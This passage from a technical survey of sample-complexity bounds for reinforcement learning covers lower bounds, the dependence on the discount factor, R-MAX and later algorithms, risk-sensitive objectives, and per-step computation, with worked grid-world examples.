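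Strehl and colleagues combine many such problems in one MDP with N + 2 states. In each of the first N states, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 + ε. Every other action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except that a state may have one action that gives 1 with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After each choice, the agent passes through one of the two extra states, one for a win and one for a loss, and then moves to one of the first N states at random.

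With ε = 0.1, the safe action is worth 0.6, a fair coin 0.5 and a favourable coin 0.7. The agent should play the favourable coin if the room has one and the safe action otherwise. A wrong choice loses at least ε. The agent can find the favourable coin only by tossing the coins many times, and a smaller ε makes it harder to distinguish from a fair one. With ε = 0.01, the reward probabilities are 0.5 and 0.52, and it takes about 600 tosses for the typical random error in an average to shrink to that difference. With ε = 0.001 it takes about 60,000, or 100 times as many tosses for an ε one tenth the size, which is where the 1/ε² comes from.

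The proof applies the bandit result by using the learner to choose arms. If the learner makes at most m wrong choices in a room, its most frequent choice after 2m + 1 visits must be the right one. A learner that made too few mistakes would therefore solve the bandit problem with fewer pulls than Mannor and Tsitsiklis's lower bound allows.

The logarithm of S appears because the learner has to succeed in every room, and learning about one room doesn't help in the others. If it makes only m wrong choices in a room, its chance of failing there is at least on the order of e^(−mε²/A), ignoring a constant in the exponent. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, it does best to spread its wrong choices evenly, so that each room has a failure probability of about δ/N. Solving for m gives (A/ε²) · ln(N/δ) wrong choices per room, or (NA/ε²) · ln(N/δ) across all N rooms. The union bound in an upper-bound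 proof divides δ in much the same way, so it loosens the bound very little in this building.

The two assumptions are that the algorithm never chooses actions at random, and that after each step it changes its policy only in the state it just visited. R-MAX meets the first but not always the second, since solving its model again can change its choices in many states at once. Strehl and colleagues make these assumptions to simplify the proof and expect the result to hold without them. That seems reasonable for this building, where a visit to one room gives no reason to act differently in another.

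Lattimore and Hutter (2012) removed most of the doubt in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* by proving a lower bound that applies to all policies. It too grows with 1/ε² and log(1/δ), and it depends more strongly on the discount factor. They also proved an upper bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors for environments where each action can lead to at most two next states.

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved a similar result for episodic problems, with an explicit constant. They assume that the algorithm plays a deterministic policy in each episode, and they let the transition probabilities change from one step of an episode to the next. For 88 states, 4 actions, episodes of 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula implies that for any such algorithm, there is an environment in which it has a more than 5% chance of having over about 26,000 poor episodes.

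R-MAX's bound contains 1/ε³, and in 2009 Strehl and colleagues left open whether the third factor of 1/ε was necessary. A year later, Szita and Szepesvári showed that it was not by proving a bound for MoR-MAX that contains only 1/ε². The 1/ε² and the ln(1/δ) are unavoidable in the worst case, because some environments are as noisy as the building with hidden coins. Kakade's bound for deterministic environments contains neither factor.

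## The discount factor

The factor 1/(1−γ) usually has the largest exponent in the polynomial. R-MAX's bound grows with the square of S, the cube of 1/ε and the sixth power of 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by a million, so the bound for the grid rises from 4×10¹³ steps to 4×10¹⁹.

### The effective horizon

A discounting agent can ignore the distant future, and a short calculation shows where the distant future begins. Rewards are at most 1, so everything from H steps ahead onwards is worth at most

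γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H/(1−γ)

Since γ^H is never more than e^(−(1−γ)H), it is enough to choose H so that e^(−(1−γ)H)/(1−γ) equals ε. Solving for H gives

H = (1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))

In the running example this is 10 × ln 100, or about 46 steps. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 × ln 1,000, or about 691, and with γ = 0.999 it is about 9,210.

Many authors leave out the logarithm and call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. Szita and Szepesvári keep the logarithm but use ln(Vmax/ε), where Vmax is any known upper limit on the values. If no value in the grid can exceed 1, this reduces H from 46 to 23.

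The number 1/(1−γ) is also the average length of a run that ends with probability 1−γ after every step, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. If rewards in such a run are not discounted, the agent has probability γ^t of reaching a reward t steps away, so its expected total is the same as the discounted sum.

A larger γ makes learning harder. It raises the largest possible value, from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 100 at γ = 0.99, so an ε of 0.1 shrinks from 1% of that value to 0.1%. It also makes the agent plan further ahead, which gives small errors in its model more steps to build up. Mistakes also count against steps further before them. If it comes late enough in the run, a single wrong action that loses one unit of reward makes 22 steps poor when γ = 0.9 and 230 when γ = 0.99.

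### R-MAX's six factors

Four of the six factors of 1/(1−γ) in R-MAX's bound come from the accuracy needed for each state-action pair. The simulation lemma requires estimates accurate to about ε(1−γ)², where one factor of 1−γ accounts for the steps over which errors build up and the other for the size of the values. The number of visits needed grows as the inverse square of this error tolerance, or 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴).

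The other two factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from converting the number of escapes into a number of steps. The agent may go through about 2Vmax/ε stretches of H steps each before it reaches an unknown state-action pair, so Vmax contributes the fifth factor and H the sixth.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the grid increases the visits per pair from 10⁸ to 10¹² and the steps the proof allows for each escape from 1,000 to 100,000.

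Three of the six factors of 1/(1−γ) come from Vmax, two through the number of visits and one through the wait for an escape. The bound that Strehl and colleagues give for users with prior knowledge therefore contains Vmax³/(1−γ)³. The other three factors measure time, so they remain even when values are known to be small.

### The same bound on another scale

Kakade's analysis of R-MAX seems to give a much better result, with only the third power of the horizon. His visit threshold is ST²/ε², where T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead. There are SA pairs, and each escape may take about T/ε steps, so the bound is

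S²AT³/ε³

ignoring constants and logarithms. But Kakade scales values to lie between 0 and 1, so his ε is a fraction of the largest possible value. To convert the sixth-power bound to his scale, write ε = ε′/(1−γ), where ε′ is the accuracy as he measures it:

S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) = S²A(1−γ)³/(ε′³(1−γ)⁶) = S²A/(ε′³(1−γ)³)

This bound is Kakade's when T = 1/(1−γ). In the running example, ε′ is 0.01 and T is 10, and his formula gives 4×10¹³, the same value as before.

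An exponent on the horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the values. The effect of increasing γ also depends on whether ε is fixed or scales with the values. When γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, R-MAX's bound grows a millionfold if ε stays at 0.1, but a thousandfold if ε stays at 1% of the largest value.

### Why some dependence is unavoidable

Strehl and colleagues left γ out of their lower bound to keep the proof simple. They did convert an older bound of Kakade's to discounted values, which gave SA/(ε(1−γ)²) · ln(1/δ), and they expected that a more careful version of their own would also contain (1−γ)². Lattimore and Hutter proved that the true exponent is at least three. For any algorithm, some MDP forces on the order of

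(SA/(ε²(1−γ)³)) · ln(1/δ)

poor steps with probability at least δ. Without the logarithm this is 4×10⁷ in the running example, a thousand times the 40,000 from the earlier lower bound.

The basic version of their hard environment has four states. The agent begins in a waiting state, where its actions have no effect, and stays there for about 1/(1−γ) steps on average. It then moves to a decision state, where all actions but one are equally likely to lead to a winning or a losing state. The remaining action is slightly more likely to lead to the winning state. The winning state gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the losing state gives 0. The agent stays in either for a long time before it returns to the waiting state.

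A win yields reward for about 1/(1−γ) steps, so increasing the chance of winning by order ε(1−γ) increases the value by about ε. Detecting an advantage this small takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) tries of each action, by the bandit result of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, which gives two factors of 1/(1−γ).

The third factor comes from the waiting state. The agent can't do anything wrong there, but under Kakade's rule, whether a step is poor depends on everything the agent will do from then on. If it is going to choose badly when the wait ends, the steps it spends waiting also count as poor, so one wrong choice can add about 1/(1−γ) poor steps. This factor depends on the rule. Under the alternative count that Szita and Szepesvári mention, which considers only the current action, no step in the waiting state would be poor.

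On Kakade's scale the lower bound is SA/(ε′²(1−γ)), which grows only in proportion to the horizon. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of poor steps, so they fill the same number of horizon-length stretches. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in episodic problems. For fixed accuracy, S and A, their algorithm learns a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes that doesn't grow with episode length. Earlier algorithms needed a number that grew with a power of the logarithm of the length. The result still allows the number of episodes to grow very fast with S or A.

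### Short numbers and long horizons

The PAC-MDP definition lets bounds grow polynomially with the horizon, 1/(1−γ). This is more lenient than the standard in most of computer science, where a number in a problem's description is usually measured by how many digits it has. A discount factor of 0.999999 has only six decimal places but gives a horizon of a million, and each further nine multiplies the horizon by ten. A bound that is polynomial in the horizon can therefore be exponential in the number of digits of γ.

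Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound shows that no algorithm can meet a bound polynomial in the number of digits in the discount factor. With ε fixed, each additional nine in the discount factor multiplies the unavoidable number of poor steps by 1,000. A bound polynomial in the number of digits in ε is also impossible, because each additional zero after the decimal point multiplies the lower bound by 100. The confidence parameter δ is different because ln(1/δ) grows only in proportion to the number of digits in δ.

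### From the sixth power to the third

The first improvements on R-MAX did not reduce the bound's dependence on the horizon. Szita and Szepesvári's bound for MoR-MAX, SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶), is better than R-MAX's in S and ε but has the same sixth power of 1/(1−γ). According to Lattimore and Hutter, the best result before theirs had a fourth power and came from an unpublished keynote talk that Peter Auer gave in 2011.

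Lattimore and Hutter reached a cubic dependence on 1/(1−γ), with an upper bound of SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) up to logarithmic factors. This matches their lower bound, but it applies only if each state-action pair has at most two possible next states and the algorithm knows which two.

A two-state example in which the agent has no choices illustrates the main idea. In the first state, the agent receives a reward of 1 and stays with probability p. Otherwise it moves to a second state, which gives no reward and which it hardly ever leaves. If p is above γ, an error in the estimate of p changes the estimated value of the first state by about that error divided by (1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, estimating this value to within ε = 0.1 requires an estimate of p that is correct to within 0.00001.

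Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible coin, so it requires about 1/0.00001², or 10¹⁰, visits, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if p is 0.995, the agent drops once in 200 visits on average, and the variance of a single outcome, p(1−p), is only about 0.005. Bernstein's inequality takes this variance into account and reduces the requirement to about 5×10⁷ visits.

This saves a factor of 1/(1−γ) for any p. If the agent rarely drops, the outcomes have a small variance. If it drops often, it doesn't stay in the first state long enough for an error in the estimate of p to build up.

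Something similar holds in larger environments. The value of the next state can have a variance of order 1/(1−γ)² at any one step. Added up with the right discounting, these variances equal the variance of the agent's total return. That return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the sum is also at most of order 1/(1−γ)², rather than the 1/(1−γ)³ it would reach if the variance were that large at each of 1/(1−γ) steps.

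Lattimore and Hutter also avoid R-MAX's fixed threshold. R-MAX requires m visits to every pair, including pairs that the agent will hardly ever reach and that barely affect its plans. Their analysis instead requires visits to each pair in proportion to how often the current policy is likely to use it. This removes the long wait for unlikely escapes, along with the third factor of 1/ε. That leaves about SA/(ε²(1−γ)²) stretches of exploration, each H steps long.

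For environments where an action can lead to more than two next states, they replace each many-way transition with a tree of two-way branches. The extra states multiply the bound by another factor of S, making the general bound S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³). They thought the restriction to two next states was probably unnecessary, but could not remove it from the sharper proof because Bernstein's inequality requires the values to be independent of the data used to estimate the transitions, and the algorithm uses those same data to choose its optimistic model.

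### Model-free algorithms catch up

Bounds improved more slowly for algorithms that don't store a model. Delayed Q-learning's bound contains the factors 1/(1−γ)⁸ and 1/ε⁴. *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reduced these to 1/(1−γ)⁷ and 1/ε². Its algorithm is ordinary Q-learning with a bonus that shrinks as the agent visits a state-action pair more often, and a learning rate of (H+1)/(H+k) on the k-th visit.

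The horizon in that learning rate keeps the agent from relying too heavily on old samples. Those samples use early estimates of the next state's value, which are far too high. With H = 46, the hundredth visit moves the estimate 32% of the way towards the new sample, compared with 1% for a rate of 1/k. Even-Dar and Mansour had already shown that a rate falling as 1/t can make the learning time exponential in 1/(1−γ).

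In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020) proved a bound that grows as 1/(1 − γ) to the power 5.5 for every ε, and another that grows as its cube for small ε. They divide the visits to each state-action pair into stages and update an estimate only when a stage ends. Shorter stages keep the estimates more up to date but leave fewer samples for each update. The stage length that best balances these two effects gives the exponent of 5.5.

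To reach the third power, they first learn a rough reference estimate of V*. They then use later samples only to estimate the difference between the reference and the current values, which is small and therefore has little variance. The number of samples needed to learn the reference doesn't depend on ε, so it becomes a negligible share of the total as ε shrinks. But ε may have to be very small, since the theorem requires it to be below the reciprocal of an unspecified polynomial in S, A and 1/(1−γ).

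Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, give a bound that is easier to use:

SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1−γ)²)

again up to logarithms. The first term matches the lower bound and dominates once ε is below 1/(S(1−γ)). That threshold is exactly 0.1 in the running example, where each term is 4×10⁷. Ma and Lee describe their algorithm as the first to reach this rate online. For the leading term at small ε, that credit belongs to Zhang and colleagues, who had it five years earlier. What Ma and Lee add is an explicit and fairly mild second term.

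EUBRL plans with a mixture of the estimated reward and a measure of its uncertainty about each state-action pair, such as one over the square root of the number of visits. The uncertainty gets more weight when it is larger. Most optimistic algorithms instead add a bonus to the estimated reward, so a poor early estimate still has its full effect.

The algorithm can also start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, but then the guarantee depends on the prior. Ma and Lee construct a two-action case in which a prior that strongly favors the wrong environment makes the agent, with high probability, keep choosing the worse action for an unlimited number of steps.

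The following table applies these bounds to the grid with ε = 0.1, leaving out all constants and logarithms.

| Source | Bound | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strehl and colleagues, R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 4×10¹³ | 4×10¹⁹ |
| Szita and Szepesvári | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 4×10¹⁰ | 4×10¹⁶ |
| Lattimore and Hutter, general case | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4×10⁹ | 4×10¹² |
| Dong and colleagues | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁷) | 4×10¹¹ | 4×10¹⁸ |
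| Zhang and colleagues, any ε | SA/(ε²(1−γ)^5.5) | 1.3×10¹⁰ | 4×10¹⁵ |
| Ma and Lee | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1−γ)²) | 8×10⁷ | 4.4×10¹⁰ |
| Lattimore and Hutter, lower bound | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4×10⁷ | 4×10¹⁰ |

The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Zhang and colleagues, like Ma and Lee, count poor steps slightly differently from Kakade. They score each step by the value the agent would get if it followed its current policy forever, while Kakade includes the changes the algorithm will make as it learns. Their rule therefore gives a lower score than Kakade's to an agent about to abandon a bad policy, and a higher score to one about to abandon a good policy.

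Better exponents do not mean equally better behaviour. In the grid, Ma and Lee's bound for EUBRL is 500,000 times smaller than R-MAX's. But on Chain, a standard test environment with five states, EUBRL collected an average return of 3,473 in 1,000 steps, about 12% more than R-MAX's 3,090.

*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) gives a different kind of online result. Its method learns from one unbroken run, and the number of samples it needs grows as 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁵) times a measure of how hard the environment is to explore. The method requires that some optimal policy explore the environment sufficiently by itself. The paper bounds the samples needed to find a good policy but not the number of poor steps in an endless run, so its result is not a PAC-MDP bound.

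### With a generative model

*Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) established the third power much earlier for learners with a simulator. It proved that about SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) calls to the simulator are enough for small ε, again by using the variance of the return instead of its largest possible value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a lower bound of the same order applies both to estimating values and to learning a policy. So, up to logarithmic factors, a learner with a simulator can do no better in the worst case than estimate the transition probabilities and plan with the estimates.

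*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) removed the remaining logarithms of ε and 1/(1−γ) from the upper bound for this simple method. Zurek and Chen also found gaps in the 2013 proof of the lower bound and proved a new one for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each pair. The third power still holds despite these gaps, because a separate proof from 2020 supports it with a slightly smaller logarithm.

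Their theorem includes its constants, which makes it possible to see how much the Õ notation hides. With probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to draw

37² · ln(16SA/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)³)

samples of each pair. In the running example, that is about 1.6 billion samples per pair and 6.4×10¹¹ in total. Without the constants and logarithms, the total would be 4×10⁷.

The leading terms with and without a simulator now agree, but a learner without a simulator may still need many more steps in total. A simulator bound counts every sample the learner draws, while a PAC-MDP bound counts only the poor steps. An agent in the divided grid may need a billion steps to reach the second half and begin sampling it, and nearly all of those steps are good ones, which the PAC-MDP bound excludes.

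### Who chooses the discount factor?

Strehl and colleagues list γ as part of the MDP, alongside the transitions and rewards, and their learner receives it as an input. Kakade treats it as one of two ways to specify how far ahead the agent should look; the other is a fixed number of steps. Sometimes the application determines γ. A company that discounts money at 5% a year has a γ of about 0.95 per year, and a robot with a 0.1% risk of breaking down permanently on each step has a γ of 0.999. But the grid's squares, moves and rewards don't determine γ, so somebody has to choose it.

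The choice of γ changes what counts as a poor step. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, or walk d unrewarded steps to a square that pays 1 per step. Walking is better if γ^d is more than 0.5, which means the square can be at most 6 steps away with γ = 0.9, and at most 68 with γ = 0.99. If the square is 20 steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 that never moves has no poor steps, although it earns half of what it could in the long run. With γ = 0.99, all its steps are poor. Lowering γ to get a smaller bound therefore also lowers the standard the agent has to meet.

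Using average reward per step avoids having to choose γ, but some property of the environment must then replace 1/(1−γ) in the bounds. One candidate is the diameter D, the longest average time to get from any state to any other using the fastest policy for that pair. In a ten-by-ten grid where one move in five fails and leaves the agent in place, the longest trip is 18 squares, so D is 18/0.8 = 22.5 steps. Zurek and Chen show that, with a generative model, SAD/ε² samples are enough to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, up to a factor of ln(SA/δ). They also show that this is the best possible rate for learners that fix their sampling in advance.

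The diameter D of the divided grid is infinite because the agent can't come back through the wall. Even if it could, D would be about a billion. The discounted bounds, however, are the same as for any other grid of this size. Discounting allows one polynomial to cover environments with traps and very long delays, but it ignores rewards that are too far away.

Zurek and Chen's other main result for average reward uses γ purely as a tool. Let b be the bias span, which is roughly the most total reward that the agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one. It is never larger than D. If 1−γ is about ε/b, a policy that is good for the discounted problem is also good on average. An accuracy of ε in average reward corresponds to ε/(1−γ) in discounted value, so the third-power bound becomes

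SA/((ε/(1−γ))² · (1−γ)³) = SA/(ε²(1−γ)) = SAb/ε³

This was the method's best rate in 2022. Later proofs lowered the bound to SAb/ε² by using the fact that values differ little between states when b is small. Here the analyst chooses γ to suit the desired accuracy, so γ does not appear in the final result.

### Goals other than expected return

All these bounds are for agents that maximise expected return. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that also care about risk, and found that the polynomial dependence on the horizon does not survive. Their agent values an uncertain outcome X at

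ρ(X) = −(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βX)]

The agent avoids risk when β is positive and seeks it when β is negative. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary expectation. A fair coin toss between 0 and 10 has an expected value of 5, but the agent values it at about 3.8 with β = 0.1 and about 0.7 with β = 1. At every step, the agent applies the formula to the value of the next state.

Even with a generative model, the number of samples needed to learn these values accurately grows as e^(|β|/(1−γ)). For β = 1, this exponential is about 22,000 when γ = 0.9 and about 10⁴³ when γ = 0.99. Mortensen and Talebi, in other work, proved a lower bound with this exponential and an upper bound with twice the exponent. Bahrami and colleagues reduced the upper bound's exponent to match, so only a polynomial gap in 1/(1−γ) remains. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized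 Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study a wider family of goals that includes this one.

For example, suppose an action normally leads to a state worth 10, but with a chance of one in 22,000 it leads to a state worth 0. This rare disaster lowers the expected value by less than 0.0005, so an ordinary agent with ε = 0.1 can safely ignore it. For a risk-averse agent with β = 1, it lowers the value by about 0.7, to 9.3, which is a drop of seven times ε. That agent has to find out whether the disaster is possible, which takes tens of thousands of samples. With γ = 0.99, the best state is worth 100, and a disaster with a chance of one in 10⁴³ matters just as much.

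This depends on β staying fixed while the horizon grows. If the user divides β by ten whenever the horizon becomes ten times longer, |β|/(1−γ) does not change and the bounds are polynomial again. The agent's attitude to risk then depends on returns measured as fractions of the largest possible return, much as ε is measured on Kakade's scale. A designer who measures losses in fixed units, such as money or injuries, can't rescale β without changing the goal.

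Aversion to risk doesn't always have this effect. Another common goal, conditional value at risk, replaces the expectation with the average over the worst share τ of outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Mortensen and Talebi's bound for learning a policy with this goal is about SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶τ²) samples, which is polynomial in the horizon. With τ = 0.05, a rare disaster can affect the value at most 20 times as much as it would affect the expectation, however long the horizon is.

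At the other extreme, some goals can't be learned from any finite number of samples. Mortensen and Talebi study a family of goals that each use a utility function to weigh gains and losses, and prove that a goal is learnable exactly when its utility is finite for every possible loss. An agent that values each action by its worst possible outcome has a goal that doesn't meet this condition. A one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster would lower an action's value as much as a certain disaster, and no number of disaster-free samples can prove that the chance is zero.

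## Computation per step

All the bounds so far limit the experience an agent needs without limiting its computation. Even R-MAX could satisfy its bound and still take impractically long to choose its next action.

R-MAX's sample bound requires the agent to find a near-optimal policy for its model but doesn't depend on how the agent finds it. Suppose the agent tests every deterministic stationary policy in turn. The ten-by-ten grid has 4¹⁰⁰ of them, so at a billion policies per second each new plan would take about 5×10⁴³ years. The bound on poor steps would stay the same, because Kakade's count increases only when the agent acts.

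An algorithm can also reduce the experience it needs by doing a lot of computation. The ideal explorer from the first section, which starts out knowing how probable each MDP is, makes the best possible use of every step, but it has to plan for everything it might learn later. Kakade notes that this amounts to planning in a partially observable MDP, where the agent can't see the whole state (here, it can't see which MDP it is in). Such planning is well known for requiring a lot of computation.

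### Data and computation

According to Kakade, perhaps the two most important questions in the study of efficient reinforcement learning are how much data an agent must collect to learn and how much computation it needs to use that data. His thesis is mainly about the first.

Samples and computation are clearly different when the agent doesn't know its environment, since no amount of computing can replace a missing observation. But in chess or backgammon the programmer knows the rules, and the agent has only what Kakade calls "computational ignorance". It can simulate as many games as it likes, and each simulated move takes computation. The number of samples is then a lower bound on the total computation, which also includes whatever the agent does with the samples. This bound applies only to methods that rely on simulation, since an algorithm that can work directly with the model's equations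 may not need any samples.

Sparse sampling, a planning method that Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, has almost the opposite strengths to R-MAX. Before every action, the agent uses a simulator to build a tree of possible futures from its current state. According to Kakade, it then acts near-optimally from every state it visits, and the number of simulator calls doesn't depend on S. But the number of calls grows exponentially with the horizon, so the agent could fail the computational part of the definition even if it took no poor steps. In the grid, even a tree with a single sample for each action would have 4⁴⁶, or about 5×10²⁷, branches at a depth of 46 steps.

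### Worst-case, amortised and total cost

Since the run never ends, the definition limits computation per step instead of in total. Per-step computation is usually measured by the worst case, the most computation the agent may have to do between two actions. Strehl and Littman argue that this may matter more for a learning agent than the total. For example, a helicopter that needs a new command every tenth of a second will crash if one command takes an hour to compute, even if the others are fast.

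The amortised computation time is the total divided by the number of steps, and it can be low despite such a wait. Suppose an agent computes for a year before its thousandth step and otherwise just looks up its actions. As the run gets longer, its average time per step falls towards that of a look-up, and this would happen even if the computation took 10⁴³ years. A limit on the long-run average would therefore exclude very little.

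A limit on every step also rules out computation that keeps growing. An agent that reread its whole history before each action would eventually exceed any such limit, because the history grows with every step. R-MAX keeps running counts instead. These counts need more digits as they grow, but the usual analysis treats any calculation with two numbers as one operation. Strehl and Littman note that dropping this simplification adds only logarithmic factors.

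### Solving R-MAX's model

R-MAX can use any method to solve its model. Strehl and colleagues chose value iteration, which starts with rough estimates of Q(s,a) and improves them in rounds. In each round, the agent recalculates Q(s,a) for every known state-action pair as the average observed reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, using the model's transition probabilities and the current estimates.

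One such recalculation is a backup. It multiplies any error in the next states' values by γ, so after i rounds the largest error is at most γ^i/(1−γ). To bring the error down to ε₁, it is enough to run

(1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε₁(1−γ)))

rounds. With ε₁ = 0.05, which is half the ε of the running example, this is 10 × ln 200, or 53 rounds. Each round has 400 backups, and each backup adds up terms for 100 possible next states. One solution therefore takes 53 × 400 × 100, or about 2.1 million operations, which is two milliseconds at a billion operations per second.

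After 53 rounds, the estimates are accurate to within 0.05, but the policy may be further than that from the best one for the model. An agent that follows slightly wrong estimates may choose slightly wrongly at every step, so it can lose up to 2/(1−γ) times their error, or 20 times in the grid. A policy within 0.05 of the best one therefore requires estimates within 0.0025. That takes 83 rounds instead of 53, because the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

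The agent seldom has to solve its model. The model changes whenever a state-action pair reaches m visits, which can happen 400 times in the grid, but Strehl and colleagues point out that the agent can skip most of the planning. As long as one action in a state is unknown, the state's highest estimate stays at 1/(1−γ), so learning about its other actions can't change the estimates in other states. The agent can therefore keep trying the state's unknown actions and solve the model only once it knows them all. It solves the model at most S times, however long it runs. On every other step, it looks up the action with the highest estimate.

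Over a run of B steps, the total cost is at most on the order of

B + (S²A(S + ln A)/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε₁(1−γ)))

where ln A is the cost of keeping each state's actions sorted by their estimates. In the grid, the 100 solutions take about 210 million operations, or a fifth of a second. So computation is not what makes R-MAX impractical there, given a sample bound of 4×10¹³ steps.

The shortcut no longer works when the user supplies an admissible heuristic. Unknown actions in the same state may then start with different estimates, and learning about one can lower the state's value. The agent therefore has to solve its model each time a state-action pair becomes known, up to SA times. Prior knowledge that reduces the bound on poor steps can thus increase the bound on planning by a factor of A.

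Kakade had already proved the limit of S planning computations in 2003. In his version of R-MAX, a state becomes known only when the agent has tried every action there often enough, so the model changes at most S times. The agent also plans a fixed number of steps ahead without discounting, which takes exactly one round per step and solves the model exactly. With 46 steps, a plan takes about 1.8 million operations, close to the figure for value iteration.

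### Larger environments

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that finding optimal behaviour in a known MDP is P-complete in the size of the environment, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. An agent with a complete table of states can therefore plan in polynomial time. The later section on hard planning problems covers environments with much shorter descriptions than such a table.

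A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. R-MAX's total planning time over a run grows with the cube of S, so planning takes a million times as long in a 100-by-100 grid as in a 10-by-10 grid, or about 59 hours instead of a fifth of a second. R-MAX spends much of this time on next states that cannot occur. A program that sums over only the five squares a move can lead to would finish planning for the larger grid in under two minutes.

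In *Efficient Planning in R-max*, Grześ and Hoey (2011) called the planning step a serious limitation on wider use of PAC-MDP algorithms. They reported that existing implementations still planned after every new state-action pair, and reduced this to once per state in the same way as Strehl and colleagues.

Grześ and Hoey also reduced the computation needed for each solution. Their planner starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. Since its value estimates start too high and can only fall, an action that isn't currently the best in its state can't become the best until the estimate for the current best action drops. The planner therefore updates only the current best action in each state, which helps most when there are many actions. In another version, it updates a state only if the state's current best action might lead to a state whose value has just changed.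 With these methods, they solved larger problems than anyone had attempted in earlier work on PAC-MDP learning.

### Replanning after every observation

Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) changes its model after each of the first m visits to a state-action pair and has to solve the model again each time. In the grid, with m = 10⁸, it may solve the model 4×10¹⁰ times, compared with 100 times for R-MAX.

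Each solution also takes more computation, because MBIE has to find the most favourable transition probabilities that its confidence intervals allow. Suppose the agent has seen a move succeed half the time and fail half the time, and the interval allows a total error of 0.2. MBIE shifts a probability of 0.1 from the worst outcomes to the most valuable state in the whole environment, even if that state is far away. To do this, it sorts the possible next states by value for every backup. In the grid, this raises the number of operations per solution from 2.1 million to about 10 million.

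Strehl and Littman also analysed a simpler version, MBIE-EB ("exploration bonus"). It uses the observed transition probabilities unchanged and adds β/√n to the estimated reward of a pair with n visits, where the user chooses β. It needs no sorting, so solving its model takes about as much computation as solving R-MAX's. Strehl and Littman suspected that MBIE-EB would learn slightly more slowly than MBIE but need less computation.

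In the grid, R-MAX and MBIE-EB therefore both take about two milliseconds per step in the worst case. But over a whole run, planning takes R-MAX a fifth of a second and may take MBIE-EB 2.7 years. Both algorithms satisfy the definition because it limits computation per step, not in total.

The 2.7-year figure is finite only because MBIE-EB stops updating its model after m visits to each state-action pair. Strehl and Littman included this cutoff mainly because their proof works only if the number of policy changes is limited. In their experiments, a very large or infinite m gave better results when computation didn't matter.

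### One backup per step

In *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, the 2006 conference paper mentioned earlier, Strehl and colleagues presented two algorithms, RTDP-RMAX and RTDP-IE, that do at most one backup per step instead of solving the model. They keep much the same models as R-MAX and MBIE-EB.

RTDP-RMAX and RTDP-IE are based on real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), a method for planning while acting in a known environment. After the agent takes action a in state s, it recalculates only Q(s,a). RTDP-RMAX does this only for state-action pairs with at least m visits, while RTDP-IE does it from the first visit and adds the bonus β/√n.

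If an action can lead to at most K next states, one backup costs on the order of K ln A operations, while solving the whole model costs at least on the order of SKA. In the grid, the most expensive step falls from 2.1 million operations to about 100, or to about five if the program skips impossible next states. (Delayed Q-learning, which doesn't store a model, needs only on the order of ln A.)

The drawback of this saving is that a change in one state's estimated value reaches earlier states only as the agent revisits them. Suppose a corridor of five squares leads to a room, and the agent has learned that the room is worthless. R-MAX would lower its estimates for the whole corridor at once, and the agent would go elsewhere. RTDP-RMAX lowers the estimate for the last square when the agent next walks from there into the room, the estimate for the square before it on the following trip, and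 so on. The agent may therefore set off down the corridor five times before the estimate for the first square falls.

These wasted trips hardly affect the sample bound. For the proof, Strehl and colleagues change RTDP-RMAX slightly so that it updates an estimate only if the estimate would fall by at least ε₁ = ε(1−γ)/2, which is 0.005 in the running example. Each estimate starts at 10 and can't fall below 0, so it can change at most 2,000 times, and all 400 estimates together can change at most 800,000 times.

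The theorem behind R-MAX's bound allows for such changes, because ζ counts them along with the escapes. A pair now counts as known only if it has m visits and its estimate is up to date, meaning that another backup would lower it by at most ε₁. The agent therefore also escapes when it takes an action with an outdated estimate, which gives

ζ ≤ SAm + SA/(ε₁(1−γ))

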